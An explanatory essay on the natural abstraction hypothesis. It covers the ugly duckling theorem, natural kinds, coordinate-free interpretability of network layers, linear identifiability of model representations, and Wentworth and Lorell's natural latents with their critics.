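To get unequal similarities, we have to give some predicates more weight than others. If "white" counts three times and everything else once, the swans score 4 and the other pairs 2. If "did not hatch first" counts three times instead, swan 2 and the duckling score 4. By weighting the predicates that apply to exactly two objects, we can produce any table of similarities. All the information about which objects are alike therefore comes from the weights.

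The theorem does not refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it assumes only a list of objects, with no distances, causal relations or differences in frequency among them. Wentworth adds structure by dividing the world into parts, some of them far apart, and asks what information about one part is available at another. If recodings could mix the gear with the rest of the gearbox, "far away from the gear" would lose its meaning. The hypothesis therefore has to start from some division into parts, which the predicates alone do not provide.

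### Innate similarity and natural properties

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connects the puzzle of the grue emeralds to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without some built-in spacing of qualities, no animal could form a habit, because all new stimuli would be equally similar to the old one. Quine uses natural selection to explain why our spacing suits the world, since creatures whose sense of similarity led to better predictions were more likely to survive.

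This explanation assumes that standards which worked in the past will go on working, which is itself an induction. Before t, creatures that expect green emeralds and creatures that expect grue ones make the same predictions, so success at prediction cannot favour one over the other. Selection might still favour green if a grue detector is harder to build because it needs a clock, but that advantage would come from the physical mechanism rather than from better predictions. Natural selection also does not explain how people refine their sense of similarity when they study something new. And it gives a reason to expect agreement only among creatures with a similar evolutionary past. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that successful AI must solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and that this one seems to be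 one to evade.

An innate sense of similarity may not even determine which categories there are. Carnap once tried to recover properties from similarity alone, by forming the largest groups in which every two members are similar. Goodman raised two objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If one object is green and black, another black and red, and a third red and green, then every two share a colour, so Carnap's method groups all three, although they have no colour in common. And if every object with some green also has some black, but other objects have black without green, the method finds the black group but misses the green one. Carnap used only whether two things are similar at all. The distances between vectors, which all rotations preserve, contain more information, but turning them into categories still requires a rule.

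David Lewis replied differently to the abundance of predicates. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) accepts that every class of things, however miscellaneous, is a property, so any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many more. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin later illustrated this with plums and lawnmowers, which both weigh less than 10,000 kg, less than 10,001 kg, and so on. Lewis's solution is that a small minority of properties are natural. Things resemble each other because they share natural properties, which are also the ones relevant to what things can cause.

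Lewis connects natural properties with the theory of universals, on which there are just enough universals to describe the world completely, with little or no redundancy. He lists "grue" among the predicates that match no universal, along with "golden or wooden" and "owned by Fred". He also doubts that there are universals for the colours. If there are none, green is imperfectly natural at best, though still more natural than grue, since naturalness comes in degrees.

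His answer assumes that some properties are objectively privileged. Lewis leaves open whether universals explain this privilege or it is a basic fact. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, illustrate Lewis's ranking with negative charge, which he would count as far more natural than the property shared by everything that has negative charge or belongs to a spoon. They report that some philosophers have adopted this way of talking enthusiastically, while others think it has seriously harmed metaphysics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a sceptical view on which the ranking reflects human concerns and purposes rather than differences in the world. Even if Lewis is right, showing that learners will converge on the natural properties would require a further argument about how learning works.

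### Recoding every layer of a network

In 2022, Wentworth similarly asked what would be left to interpret in a neural network if the method of interpretation could not depend on coordinates. Interpretability researchers assign meaning to individual neurons or to directions in a representation, but he suspected that neither was quite right.

Let xᵢ be the representation at layer i and fᵢ the function that computes the next one, so that xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ). Replace xᵢ with gᵢ(xᵢ), where gᵢ is any smooth reversible map. To leave the network's output unchanged, replace the function before this layer with gᵢ∘fᵢ₋₁ and the one after it with fᵢ∘gᵢ⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

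fᵢ∘gᵢ⁻¹∘gᵢ∘fᵢ₋₁ = fᵢ∘fᵢ₋₁.

The rotation of the two-layer linear network in the first section cancelled in the same way, but here gᵢ can be nonlinear and can differ from layer to layer. Activation functions such as ReLU no longer prevent the cancellation, because the next layer undoes gᵢ before it does anything else.

One property that survives is the number of independent directions that a layer passes on. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each output changes when each input changes, and its rank is this number. Consider the layer f(x, y) = (x + y, 2x + 2y). Its Jacobian is

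J = [1 1; 2 2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Raising x and lowering y by the same amount has no effect on the output, so the rank is 1. A recoding of the input and output changes J to BJA⁻¹, where A and B are the Jacobians of the two recodings. Both are invertible, so the rank stays the same. In Wentworth's example, a layer of 512 numbers determines the next 512 through a summary of only 22. However we recode the two layers, a 22-number summary will still be enough.

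Near any single point, nothing else about the layer survives. We can choose A and B to turn any matrix of rank r into one with r ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In the small example, let the new inputs be u = x + y and v = x − y, and replace the second output with itself minus twice the first. The layer then sends (u, v) to (u, 0).

If any coordinates are allowed, we can always find sparse ones, so finding them is therefore not evidence about the network. The change of coordinates reduced the Jacobian from four non-zero entries to one, but we could have reduced any rank-1 matrix of the same size to one non-zero entry. If the layer is reversible, we can also label each output with the input that produced it, which turns the layer into the identity map. Repeating this for a whole stack of reversible layers makes every representation a copy of the input.

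Rank can also be computed for several layers composed together. If one layer sends (x, y) to (x, 0) and the next does the same, the two together have rank 1. If the next sends (x, y) to (0, y) instead, the two together send everything to zero, although each still has rank 1. Recoding the representation between them can't change this, because its effects on the two layers cancel when they are composed.

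As a practical test, Wentworth suggests computing the singular values of the layer's Jacobian at many inputs and checking whether most of them are consistently close to zero. These values measure how strongly the layer passes on each direction. But a reversible recoding can change the approximate rank, even though it preserves the exact rank. For example, the layer (x, y) → (x, 0.001y) nearly ignores y, but multiplying its second output by 1,000 turns it into the identity map. To say that a layer nearly discards something, we need a scale for judging which effects are small, and we have no fixed scale if every recoding is allowed.

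Wentworth uses a discrete example to look for structure beyond the neighbourhood of a single point. Two functions each map the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to itself. The first sends 1, 2 and 3 to one output and 4 and 5 to another. The second sends 1, 2, 3 and 4 to one output and 5 to another. In both cases, a two-value summary of the input is enough to determine the output. But no relabelling of the inputs and outputs turns one function into the other, because their level sets, the groups of inputs with the same output, have sizes 3 and 2 for the first function and 4 and 1 for the second.

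Only the sizes of the level sets survive. If two functions have level sets of the same sizes, we can turn one into the other by matching the sets, their members and their outputs. The 5⁵ = 3,125 functions from the five values to themselves therefore reduce to seven up to relabelling, one for each way to split five values into groups when only the group sizes matter. The ugly duckling theorem reflects the same symmetry. Relabelling the birds can turn any pair into any other, so a measure of similarity that treats all labellings alike must give every pair the same score.

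For continuous representations, smooth reversible maps preserve the topological shape of a level set but not its size, since such a map can stretch a finite interval (without its endpoints) over the whole number line. For example, the inputs for which x² + y² = 1 form a circle, while those for which x = 1 form a line. Both functions have rank 1 at each of these points, but no smooth reversible map turns the circle into the line. Level sets can also be in several pieces, or knotted.

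Wentworth guessed that low-dimensional summaries of this kind would account for a bit less than half of what there is to interpret in a network, and topology for a small amount more. Even together, they provide little basis for deciding which categories are natural. Suppose one region of a representation contains the codes for melons and another contains the codes for some arbitrary mixture of melons and apples. After any recoding, both regions still contain the codes for the same fruit, so both categories survive. But if both regions are single solid blobs, they have the same topology, which gives no reason to call one more natural.

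### Restricting the recodings

Wentworth concluded that some recodings had to be ruled out, and considered using the structure of the data to do so. Text has an order and pictures have neighbouring pixels, and an arbitrary recoding of the input would destroy both. But this would rely on the researcher's knowledge of the data, and he wanted to use only what the network had learned. A commenter added that the axes of the data should stop mattering at the first layer that mixes all its inputs. A convolutional layer, common in image networks, does not mix all its inputs, because it combines only pixels within a small window. Similarly, a transformer keeps a separate vector for each piece of text.

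Wentworth thought the random initial weights were more promising. Coordinates that make every layer sparse always exist, but a slight change in the weights that hardly affects what the network does may change those coordinates completely. An interpretation in those coordinates would be fragile, so he proposed allowing only recodings that are not very sensitive to the weights.

The starting distribution of weights is usually the same in every direction, so it does not favour any set of axes. It might still favour rotations over nonlinear recodings, because a rotation of the weights turns all data points together, while a nonlinear recoding can turn them by different amounts. Wentworth pointed out that people discussing privileged bases usually take the restriction to rotations for granted, and that a coordinate-free theory would have to derive it.

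Training might also favour some coordinates. Wentworth guessed that this would mostly lead back to the restriction based on sensitivity to the weights, and that one should then use a coordinate-free approach to study the whole training process, not just the trained network.

Another commenter suggested making the problem more tractable by allowing only recodings that let the layer functions still be written, at least approximately, as a neural network. For example, 2·ReLU(3x) equals 6·ReLU(x), so we can divide a unit's incoming weight by 3 and multiply its outgoing weight by 3.

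In statistics, a model's parameters are identifiable if its observable behaviour determines them. ReLU networks are generically identifiable up to the order of their units and a positive rescaling of each unit, although the theorems make different assumptions about the architecture. If these are the only recodings allowed, sparsity becomes informative again, because reordering and rescaling cannot turn a zero into another number.

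The exceptions are networks that contain more units than they need. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x), and the next layer adds the first to twice the second. The total is 3·ReLU(x), which we could also get by using three times the first unit and ignoring the second. The second unit's incoming weights could then take any values. Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of producing such an exception, but training does not draw weights at random. Engineers can often remove many weights from a trained network with little loss of accuracy, so training may bring networks close to the exceptions. The theorems also apply only to networks that compute exactly the same function.

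Under this restriction a network's coordinates are much less arbitrary, but this gives little support to the claim that different systems converge on the same abstractions. Few recodings are allowed because an engineer has already chosen the architecture. Wentworth's hypothesis covers a wide variety of architectures, but these theorems do not relate the axes of a ReLU network to those of a system built differently.

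### What a model's outputs determine

One can assume much less about the architecture and still ask how far a model's outputs determine its final representation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that assign probabilities to labels in this way:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Here x is an input, such as a picture or some text, and y is a label or a possible next word. The embedding f(x) is the model's final representation of the input, a vector of M numbers, and the unembedding g(y) is a vector of the same length for each y. This form covers language models such as GPT-2 and many image classifiers. In the theory, f and g can be any functions that arbitrarily large networks could compute.

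Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give the same probabilities for every input. Choose a reference label y₀. Dividing p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x) cancels the sum in the denominator, so

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Now take M other labels. Write the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the other model to get L′. Since the probabilities are equal, Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If L is invertible, then

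f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The two representations are therefore linear recodings of each other. Several earlier papers had proved this result, which researchers call linear identifiability.

The proof requires the label differences to span all M dimensions, and A is invertible only if the embeddings do too. This is plausible for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and vectors of roughly a thousand numbers. It can fail for image classifiers. With ten labels and a representation of 512 numbers, the differences span at most nine dimensions, so the outputs leave at least 503 dimensions unconstrained.

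When the condition holds, a category with a flat boundary in one model has a flat boundary in the other, though distances, angles and sparsity along the axes may all differ. Nielsen and colleagues argue that a measure of similarity should ignore exactly the changes that leave the model's output distribution the same. Raghu and co-workers took a similar view in the dispute with Kornblith over linear maps. But when the representations change, the outputs stay the same only if the unembeddings change to compensate, so Nielsen and colleagues' measure uses both the representations and the unembeddings.

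Real models never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen and colleagues prove that whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent representations depends on how one measures the difference between outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p′) over the outputs that the first model predicts, where p and p′ are the probabilities that the first and second models give an output. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For any positive KL divergence, however small, Nielsen and colleagues construct two models at least that close whose embeddings are far from being linear recodings of each other.

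In a six-label version of their construction, the unembeddings are evenly spaced around a circle, each with length ρ, and each input's embedding has length 1 and points towards the correct label. A picture of a truck then scores ρ for "truck" and ρ/2 for each of the two neighbouring labels, so "truck" is e^(ρ/2) times as probable as either neighbour, or about 4.5 times when ρ is 3 and about 8,100 times when ρ is 18. A second model has the labels in a different order around the circle, with each cluster of inputs moved along with its label. Both models classify trucks correctly, but the next most likely labels differ. As ρ grows, the probability of every wrong label approaches zero, so the KL divergence between the two models does too. The embeddings do not change as ρ grows, and for a suitable reordering no linear map turns one model's arrangement into the other's.

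In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for representations that are linear recodings of each other, never rose above 0.001. So if each input has a single correct label, two models can both fit their training data almost perfectly and still have very different representations.

They also looked for this mechanism by training networks with two-dimensional final representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had similar test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, higher than at the start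 of the simulation, so their outputs were not especially close. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also restricts which clusters can be neighbours in a way that a larger representation might not.

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between distributions, which compares differences in log-probability after dividing them by how much they vary. A very unlikely label can therefore count as much as a likely one. If two models are within ε on this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Since the dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, the bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions, and the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. For 1,000 dimensions, the threshold is 0.0005.

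The relative probabilities of unlikely answers thus affect the geometry of a representation much more than they affect accuracy. This matters for language models because often all but a few next words have almost no probability. Two models can both predict well and still arrange their concepts differently, so the case for convergence has to rely on something else, such as a tendency of training to produce some solutions more than others. There is some evidence of such a tendency. When Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial classification task, with twenty random starts at each size, the wider networks had more similar output distributions and more similar representations. These results are for the final layer, and which recodings the outputs permit in earlier layers is still an open problem.

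## Whether the category "dog" depends on the properties measured

The ugly duckling theorem applies to bare objects, but Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell start from a world divided into parts and look for categories in what the parts have in common. One of their main examples is "dog".

### Clusters in a space of properties

We can picture each animal as a point in a space with one axis for each property we might measure. Dogs form a cluster in this space, and the word "dog" refers to that cluster. A three-legged dog still belongs to the cluster, as a point near its edge. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, by Wentworth and Lorell, defines the category by the cluster's statistics rather than by a boundary with all the dogs on one side.

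But different axes can give different clusters, as k-means did when we stretched one side of a rectangle, so someone apparently has to choose the axes first. Wentworth and Lorell reply that dogs cluster together on almost any broad selection of properties. We could sort animals by genome, or by face, fur and bark, and find a cluster of dogs either way. They therefore propose looking for clusters that hardly change with the choice of axes.

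Nobody can reconstruct an animal's genome from a recording of its bark, so genome, fur and bark are not the same information in different coordinates. Strictly, then, this reply is about which variables an observer measures, not which coordinates the observer uses for them.

A simple model shows why such clusters can be robust. Suppose the average dog and the average cat differ by one standard deviation on each of many properties, and that within each species the properties vary independently along bell curves. If we measure one property and assign each animal to the nearer average, we misclassify 31% of them. With 25 properties, we misclassify 0.6%. Two people who each measured a different set of 25 properties would therefore disagree about at most 1.2% of the animals. But if one of them stretched a single axis tenfold, that person's error rate would rise to 27%, because the stretched property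 would outweigh the other 24 combined. The reply works when there are many informative properties and none dominates.

Wentworth and Lorell also argue from the way people learn words. A one-megabyte image contains about 8 million bits, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort all such images into dogs and non-dogs. Picking out an arbitrary one of these would take about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples, but people usually understand what someone means by "dog" after one to five. People must therefore do nearly all of the search for candidate categories before they hear the word. And since no two people have seen the same dogs, the candidates must be things that people can discover from different samples. One reader objected that learners already have concepts such as "animal", "head" and "leg", so they only have to notice how dogs differ from other mammals. In either case, the argument shows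 agreement among humans, who have similar brains and senses.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell give a precise form to the idea of a category that shows up in many measurements. A latent variable is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as an animal's genome and its bark. A latent variable L is a natural latent over these parts if it meets two conditions.

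- **Mediation:** once we know L, neither part tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) P(X₂ | L).
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to determine L. In symbols, L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

In Wentworth and Lorell's opening example, Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy of the green lines only, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures because they satisfy two conditions. Both pictures contain all of them (redundancy), and once we know them, Alice's purple lines don't help us predict Bob's (mediation). Together, the conditions ensure that the latent includes everything the pictures share and nothing else. Alice's whole picture would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because we can't work it out from Bob's. Half of the green lines would satisfy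 redundancy, but the pictures would still share the other half, so mediation would fail.

Whether an animal is a dog is a natural latent over its properties, because we can tell from its genome, its face or its bark, and many of these should be roughly independent once we know the species. The general properties of dogs are also a natural latent, over dogs. A single dog does not determine them, since it might have three legs, so we have to divide dogs into large random sets of perhaps 1,000 each and treat each set as one part. These properties include a typical genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody has memorised. People seem to treat dogs as roughly independent given some general facts, even though they don't know most of those facts. Wentworth and Lorell consider it an open question why this is useful.

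Some systems have no natural latent. One example is a system whose parts are three flips of a coin with an unknown bias (probability of landing heads). The bias mediates, because the flips are independent once we know it, but one flip is not enough to determine it. Any other candidate would have to be a function of the first flip, which is a single bit, so it could only be the flip's outcome or a constant. The outcome fails because it cannot be determined from the other flips, and a constant fails because the flips are not independent. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, heads on the first flip raises the chance of heads on the second from 1/2 to 2/3.

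With 1,000 flips, the two parts can be the first 500 and the last 500. The bias still mediates between them, and either half now gives a good estimate of it, typically to within about two percentage points. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent, closer to an exact one than with 3 flips but still not especially close. If we round the bias to the nearest tenth, we start with about 3.4 bits of uncertainty about it, and seeing one half of the flips still leaves roughly half a bit on average. Finer rounding would leave more uncertainty, and coarser rounding would make the rounded value a worse mediator.

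### Why natural latents are unique

Two people who look for a natural latent over the same parts cannot find different ones. This follows from the more general theorem that if a variable M satisfies mediation and a variable R satisfies redundancy, then M determines R. Intuitively, this is because both parts contain R, and M must contain everything they share. When R takes discrete values, the proof has four steps.

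1. Fix a value m of M. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M = m.
2. Functions of independent variables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given M = m.
3. Both functions equal R. Let p be the probability that R = r given M = m. The probability that both functions equal r is then p, but by independence it is also p × p.
4. Since p = p², p is either 0 or 1. This holds for every r, so R has only one possible value given m, and M determines R.

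Suppose L and L′ are both natural latents over X₁ and X₂. L mediates and L′ is redundant, so L determines L′. By the same argument, L′ determines L, so the two are relabellings of each other, like a length in inches and the same length in centimetres. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable.

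The proof does not show that a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell point out in their 2025 paper that an exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value whichever part we calculate it from and the parts are independent given that quantity. Most of the interesting cases are approximate, so these cases need a version of the theorem that allows for error.

We can measure the failure of mediation by I(X₁; X₂ | M), the number of bits that the parts still share when we know M. The failure of redundancy is H(R | X₁) or H(R | X₂), the number of bits of uncertainty about R that remain when we know one part. Two inequalities connect these errors to H(R | M), the uncertainty about R that remains when we know M:

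H(R | M) ≤ I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | X₁)
I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₂)

The first holds because any uncertainty about R that remains once we know M either goes away when we also learn X₁ or would remain if we knew only X₁. The second holds because, once we know M, the information X₁ adds about R is at most the information it adds about X₂ plus the uncertainty about R that remains given X₂. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and both redundancy errors are at most ε_red, then M determines R to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

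Wentworth and Lorell describe an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is 0. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, mostly from cases where the bias is close to one half. The bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is at most half of that, because the first batch determines its own median exactly, which makes one of the two redundancy errors zero.

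### When one agent's latent translates into another's

The 2025 paper applies these results to two agents, again called Alice and Bob, who may explain the same observations in different ways. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents assign the same probabilities to the observations, that they agree on how to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent mediates between these parts. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, exactly when her latent is natural.

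If her latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator must determine it by the theorem above. For the converse, Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because once we know X₁, learning X₂ tells us nothing more about X₁. For Alice's guarantee to hold, X₁ must then determine her latent. Bob might also use X₂, so X₂ must determine her latent too, which makes it redundant.

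Both directions still hold approximately when mediation and redundancy hold only approximately. But the assumption that the agents agree about the observations is strong. Nielsen and colleagues found that two models with nearly identical outputs can have very different internal representations, and agents who have learned from different data will not agree exactly. The guarantee also ensures only that Bob's latent contains Alice's. His may contain a great deal more that she cannot express, and he need not represent her latent separately.

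In *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell set out an earlier form of the theory, which required only that the two parts give the same information about the latent, even if neither determines it. They later judged its guarantees much less satisfying. They switched to the stricter definition after proving that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too.

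None of these theorems shows that learning systems will form natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect that they will. A system with limited capacity that predicts one part from another should tend towards the smallest mediator. A system whose conclusions must remain valid when individual inputs are missing should tend towards redundant variables.

### What recoding the parts changes

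Natural latents are preserved under a far wider range of recodings than the categories in the earlier sections, because they don't depend on the distances and straight lines that k-means and convexity rely on. Suppose we replace X₁ with g₁(X₁) and X₂ with g₂(X₂), where g₁ and g₂ are any reversible maps. Each part still determines L, because we can undo the map and then apply f₁ or f₂. The parts are also still independent given L. For example, we could write the genome in a different alphabet and replace the recording of the bark with its frequency spectrum, and "dog" would remain a natural latent over the two. The approximate version still holds too, because reversible maps of the separate parts do not change any of the errors.

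The same holds for Goodman's "grue". Someone who described each emerald by its date and whether it is grue, instead of by its date and colour, would be recoding each emerald separately, and so would find the same natural latents over sets of emeralds as we do. But the two conditions identify only the information that the emeralds share, so they give no reason to prefer the word "green" for expressing it.

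The protection ends when a recoding mixes the parts, as the following example shows. It is a worked illustration and not a published result. Let L be 5 for a dog and −5 for a cat, and suppose we take two measurements of each animal:

X₁ = L + e₁
X₂ = L + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are independent errors that follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. L is very nearly an exact natural latent. The sign of either measurement gives the species, with less than one error in a million, and once we know the species only the independent errors remain. Now we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are the sum and the difference, each divided by √2:

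S = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 = √2 L + (e₁ + e₂)/√2
D = (X₁ − X₂)/√2 = (e₁ − e₂)/√2

L cancels out of D. If a dog has errors of 0.6 and −0.4, its measurements are 5.6 and 4.6, which give S = 7.2 and D = 0.7. A cat with the same errors has S = −6.9 and the same D. D therefore does not help identify the species, so L fails the redundancy condition. Because the errors follow bell curves with equal variance, their sum and difference are independent, so S and D have no information in common. The only natural latent over them is a constant. No information about the species has been lost, since S alone identifies it more reliably than X₁ or X₂ did.

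Rotation does not affect k-means, however, so the clusters remain. Stretching one axis can change the clusters, but it leaves the natural latent unchanged because it acts on one part at a time. Clusters and natural latents are therefore sensitive to different recodings, even though Wentworth and Lorell use both to describe the category "dog".

Mixing can also create a natural latent. S and D share nothing when treated as the parts, but rotating them back gives X₁ and X₂, which share L. The total information in a system therefore doesn't determine whether a natural latent exists. The theory avoids depending on the axes within each part by depending instead on how the system is divided into parts.

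### Who chooses the parts

Chan, Lang and Jenner had already raised this problem in *Natural Abstractions*, with an example from physics. Suppose we know that two particles are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. We can then infer the sign of one position from the other. But we could also describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and on their account the redundant information then disappears. Physicists use both descriptions, and it is unclear which has the right variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner add that copying a variable or merging several into one can also change what is redundant. For example, if X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, everything in X₁, including its noise, is a natural latent.

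Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Causes act locally, and an agent's senses do not normally mix the states of five distant patches of space into a single reading. The remaining choice is how to describe each patch, which does not affect the latent. One critic doubted that this restriction was enough. Describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable, but it mixes the positions of all the particles. A long series of local changes in overlapping neighbourhoods can also add up to a change that mixes many distant variables.

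Locality is most convincing when the parts are separate pieces of matter, such as two dogs or two halves of a gear, and it helps less when they are properties. An animal's genome is in nearly every cell of its body, including the cells that grow its fur, so "genome" and "fur" do not occupy separate regions of space. The units in a fully connected layer of a neural network have no spatial arrangement that matters to the computation, so locality does not tell us how to divide the layer into parts.

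### Is the definition circular?

The general properties of dogs depend on which animals count as dogs, which in turn depends on those properties. Wentworth answers that two definitions can refer to each other and still be meaningful. The equations x = 2y and y = x/2 are the same equation written twice, so infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy them. But x = 2y and y = x − 3 have one solution, x = 6 and y = 3.

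Clustering algorithms work like the second pair. Suppose six animals weigh 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13 kg, and we start with the poor guess that the two clusters have means of 1 and 2. Assigning each animal to the nearer mean puts the lightest in one cluster and the rest, whose mean is 8.2, in the other. Reassigning the animals using means of 1 and 8.2 gives the groups 1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13. Their means are 2 and 12, and further rounds change nothing. Data can have more than one such stable solution, but Wentworth and Lorell expect the environment to provide a fairly small, discrete set of natural categories from which we can choose. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted in 2023 that no existing theorem showed this discreteness.

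A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's essay raised a different worry about circularity, that we consider genomes, fur and barks only because we already know what dogs are like. Since we could measure almost infinitely many other properties, the reader said, the argument only moves the choice from the objects to their properties. Wentworth agreed that the choice of axes is a separate problem and said he expects robustness to address it.

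Robustness alone can't settle this, because "most choices of axes" has a meaning only once we have a set of axes to choose from. Suppose we take 25 measurements of the kind in the worked illustration, each equal to L plus its own error. A rotation can collect all of L in one axis and leave none in the other 24. Any five of the original measurements would be enough to identify the species, but five of the rotated axes picked at random would fail to identify it four times out of five. We could sensibly reject the rotated axes because each mixes many unrelated measurements and no ordinary instrument reads such a mixture, but this again assumes that we know which measurements are separate.

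### Information that no single part contains

Redundancy excludes anything that we can learn only by combining parts. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip, and X₂ is the same as X₁ if an animal is a dog and the opposite if it is not. We can tell whether the animal is a dog from X₁ and X₂ together, but either one alone gives no information about it. If half of the animals are dogs, X₁ and X₂ are also independent, so their only natural latent is a constant.

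The dog example has a practical problem if the parts are single atoms, because the state of one atom is compatible with its belonging to a dog, a cat or an elephant. We can avoid this by using larger pieces of the animal, or pieces that contain DNA. But a critic described a precisely built nanomachine in which the position of one arm is compatible with the machine either travelling or gathering resources. There may be no small piece of this machine that reveals what the whole machine is doing.

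Wentworth accepts that the theory does not yet handle such cases. The strict redundancy condition is too strong for atoms. A looser version, which requires only that we can recover the latent when any one part is missing, is too weak, because a dog can lose far more than one atom and still be recognisable. He has considered requiring that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough to identify the dog. The simplest form of this condition fails, because one can encode information so that one can recover it from any 2% of the parts but learn nothing about it from any smaller set. Such codes require each part to hold an enormous amount of information, so he hopes a limit on the size of the parts might rule them out.

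Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the theory also fails to account for how hard information is to extract. For example, cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even when the output completely determines the input. Bob's latent might likewise determine Alice's even if computing hers from his is practically impossible. Wentworth agreed with this criticism in 2023, when he was working on how systems encode abstractions. The 2025 theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is practical to compute.

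### Too many latents, and the axes inside them

A critic also pointed out that the conditions may allow too many categories. A group of 20 dogs contains more than a million smaller groups. The grey dogs with three legs, for example, share everything that dogs share, plus their colour and number of legs. If each such group has its own natural latent, no learner could store them all, and the theory needs another rule for which ones a learner will form.

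One response is that mediation excludes more categories than it seems to. Two fir trees share more with each other than either shares with an acacia. A variable that we could work out from any tree would leave out what is special to firs, so two firs would not be independent given that variable. The set of all trees therefore has no natural latent. But "fir" and "acacia" may each have one, and "tree" may be a natural latent over these kinds. Categories could form levels this way, though the response does not explain why a learner would form the category "dog" rather than "grey dog with three legs".

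Uniqueness also leaves open how to divide a single latent into separate concepts. Any small patch of a rotating gear reveals both the gear's speed and its temperature. Chan, Lang and Jenner include in the natural abstraction hypothesis the claim that speed and temperature are natural while arbitrary combinations of them are not. But the theory defines only the shared information as a whole. Since two natural latents can differ by any reversible recoding, the pair (speed, temperature) and the pair (speed + temperature, speed − temperature) are the same natural latent. The question of which basis to choose therefore arises again within the latent. Comparisons with other parts of the world can sometimes answer it. For instance, the gear's speed is related to that of the next gear, while its temperature is related to that of the surrounding air. Whether speed and temperature can be separated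 this way depends on which other parts we compare the gear with.

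## Gas variables and what an observer can sense or wants to know

For a gas, unlike a gear, a single equation shows exactly which summaries carry the same information. This has made a gas in a cylinder with a piston the standard example of a natural abstraction. Critics use the same example to argue that the summary depends on the observer.

### Pressure, temperature and density

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. Once the air has settled, we can find the temperature, pressure and density of the rest from any small chunk. If we know those three numbers, learning more about one chunk doesn't help us predict another chunk some distance away. The three numbers are therefore a natural latent over the chunks.

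We need only two of them, because air very nearly obeys the ideal gas law. The university notes *Just a taste of thermodynamics* give it in the form common in fluid dynamics:

p = ρRT

Here p is the pressure, ρ the density, T the temperature in kelvins, and R a constant, about 287 for air in standard units. Air at 300 K (27 °C) with a density of 1.2 kg per cubic metre has a pressure of about 103,000 pascals, slightly more than normal atmospheric pressure. Any two of pressure, density and temperature determine the third, so each pair is a recoding of the others. Similarly, Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that for an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, pressure and volume define the same macrostates (sets of detailed states that an observer treats as one) as temperature and entropy do.

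This recoding preserves the natural latent but changes which categories are convex. Suppose a second sample of air has a temperature of 600 K and a density of 0.6. Its pressure is also 103,000 pascals. The midpoint between the two samples, at 450 K and 0.9, has a pressure of about 116,000 pascals. The category "air below 110,000 pascals" contains both samples but not their midpoint, so it is not convex in temperature and density. It is convex in pressure and density because its boundary there is flat.

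### Joining two cylinders

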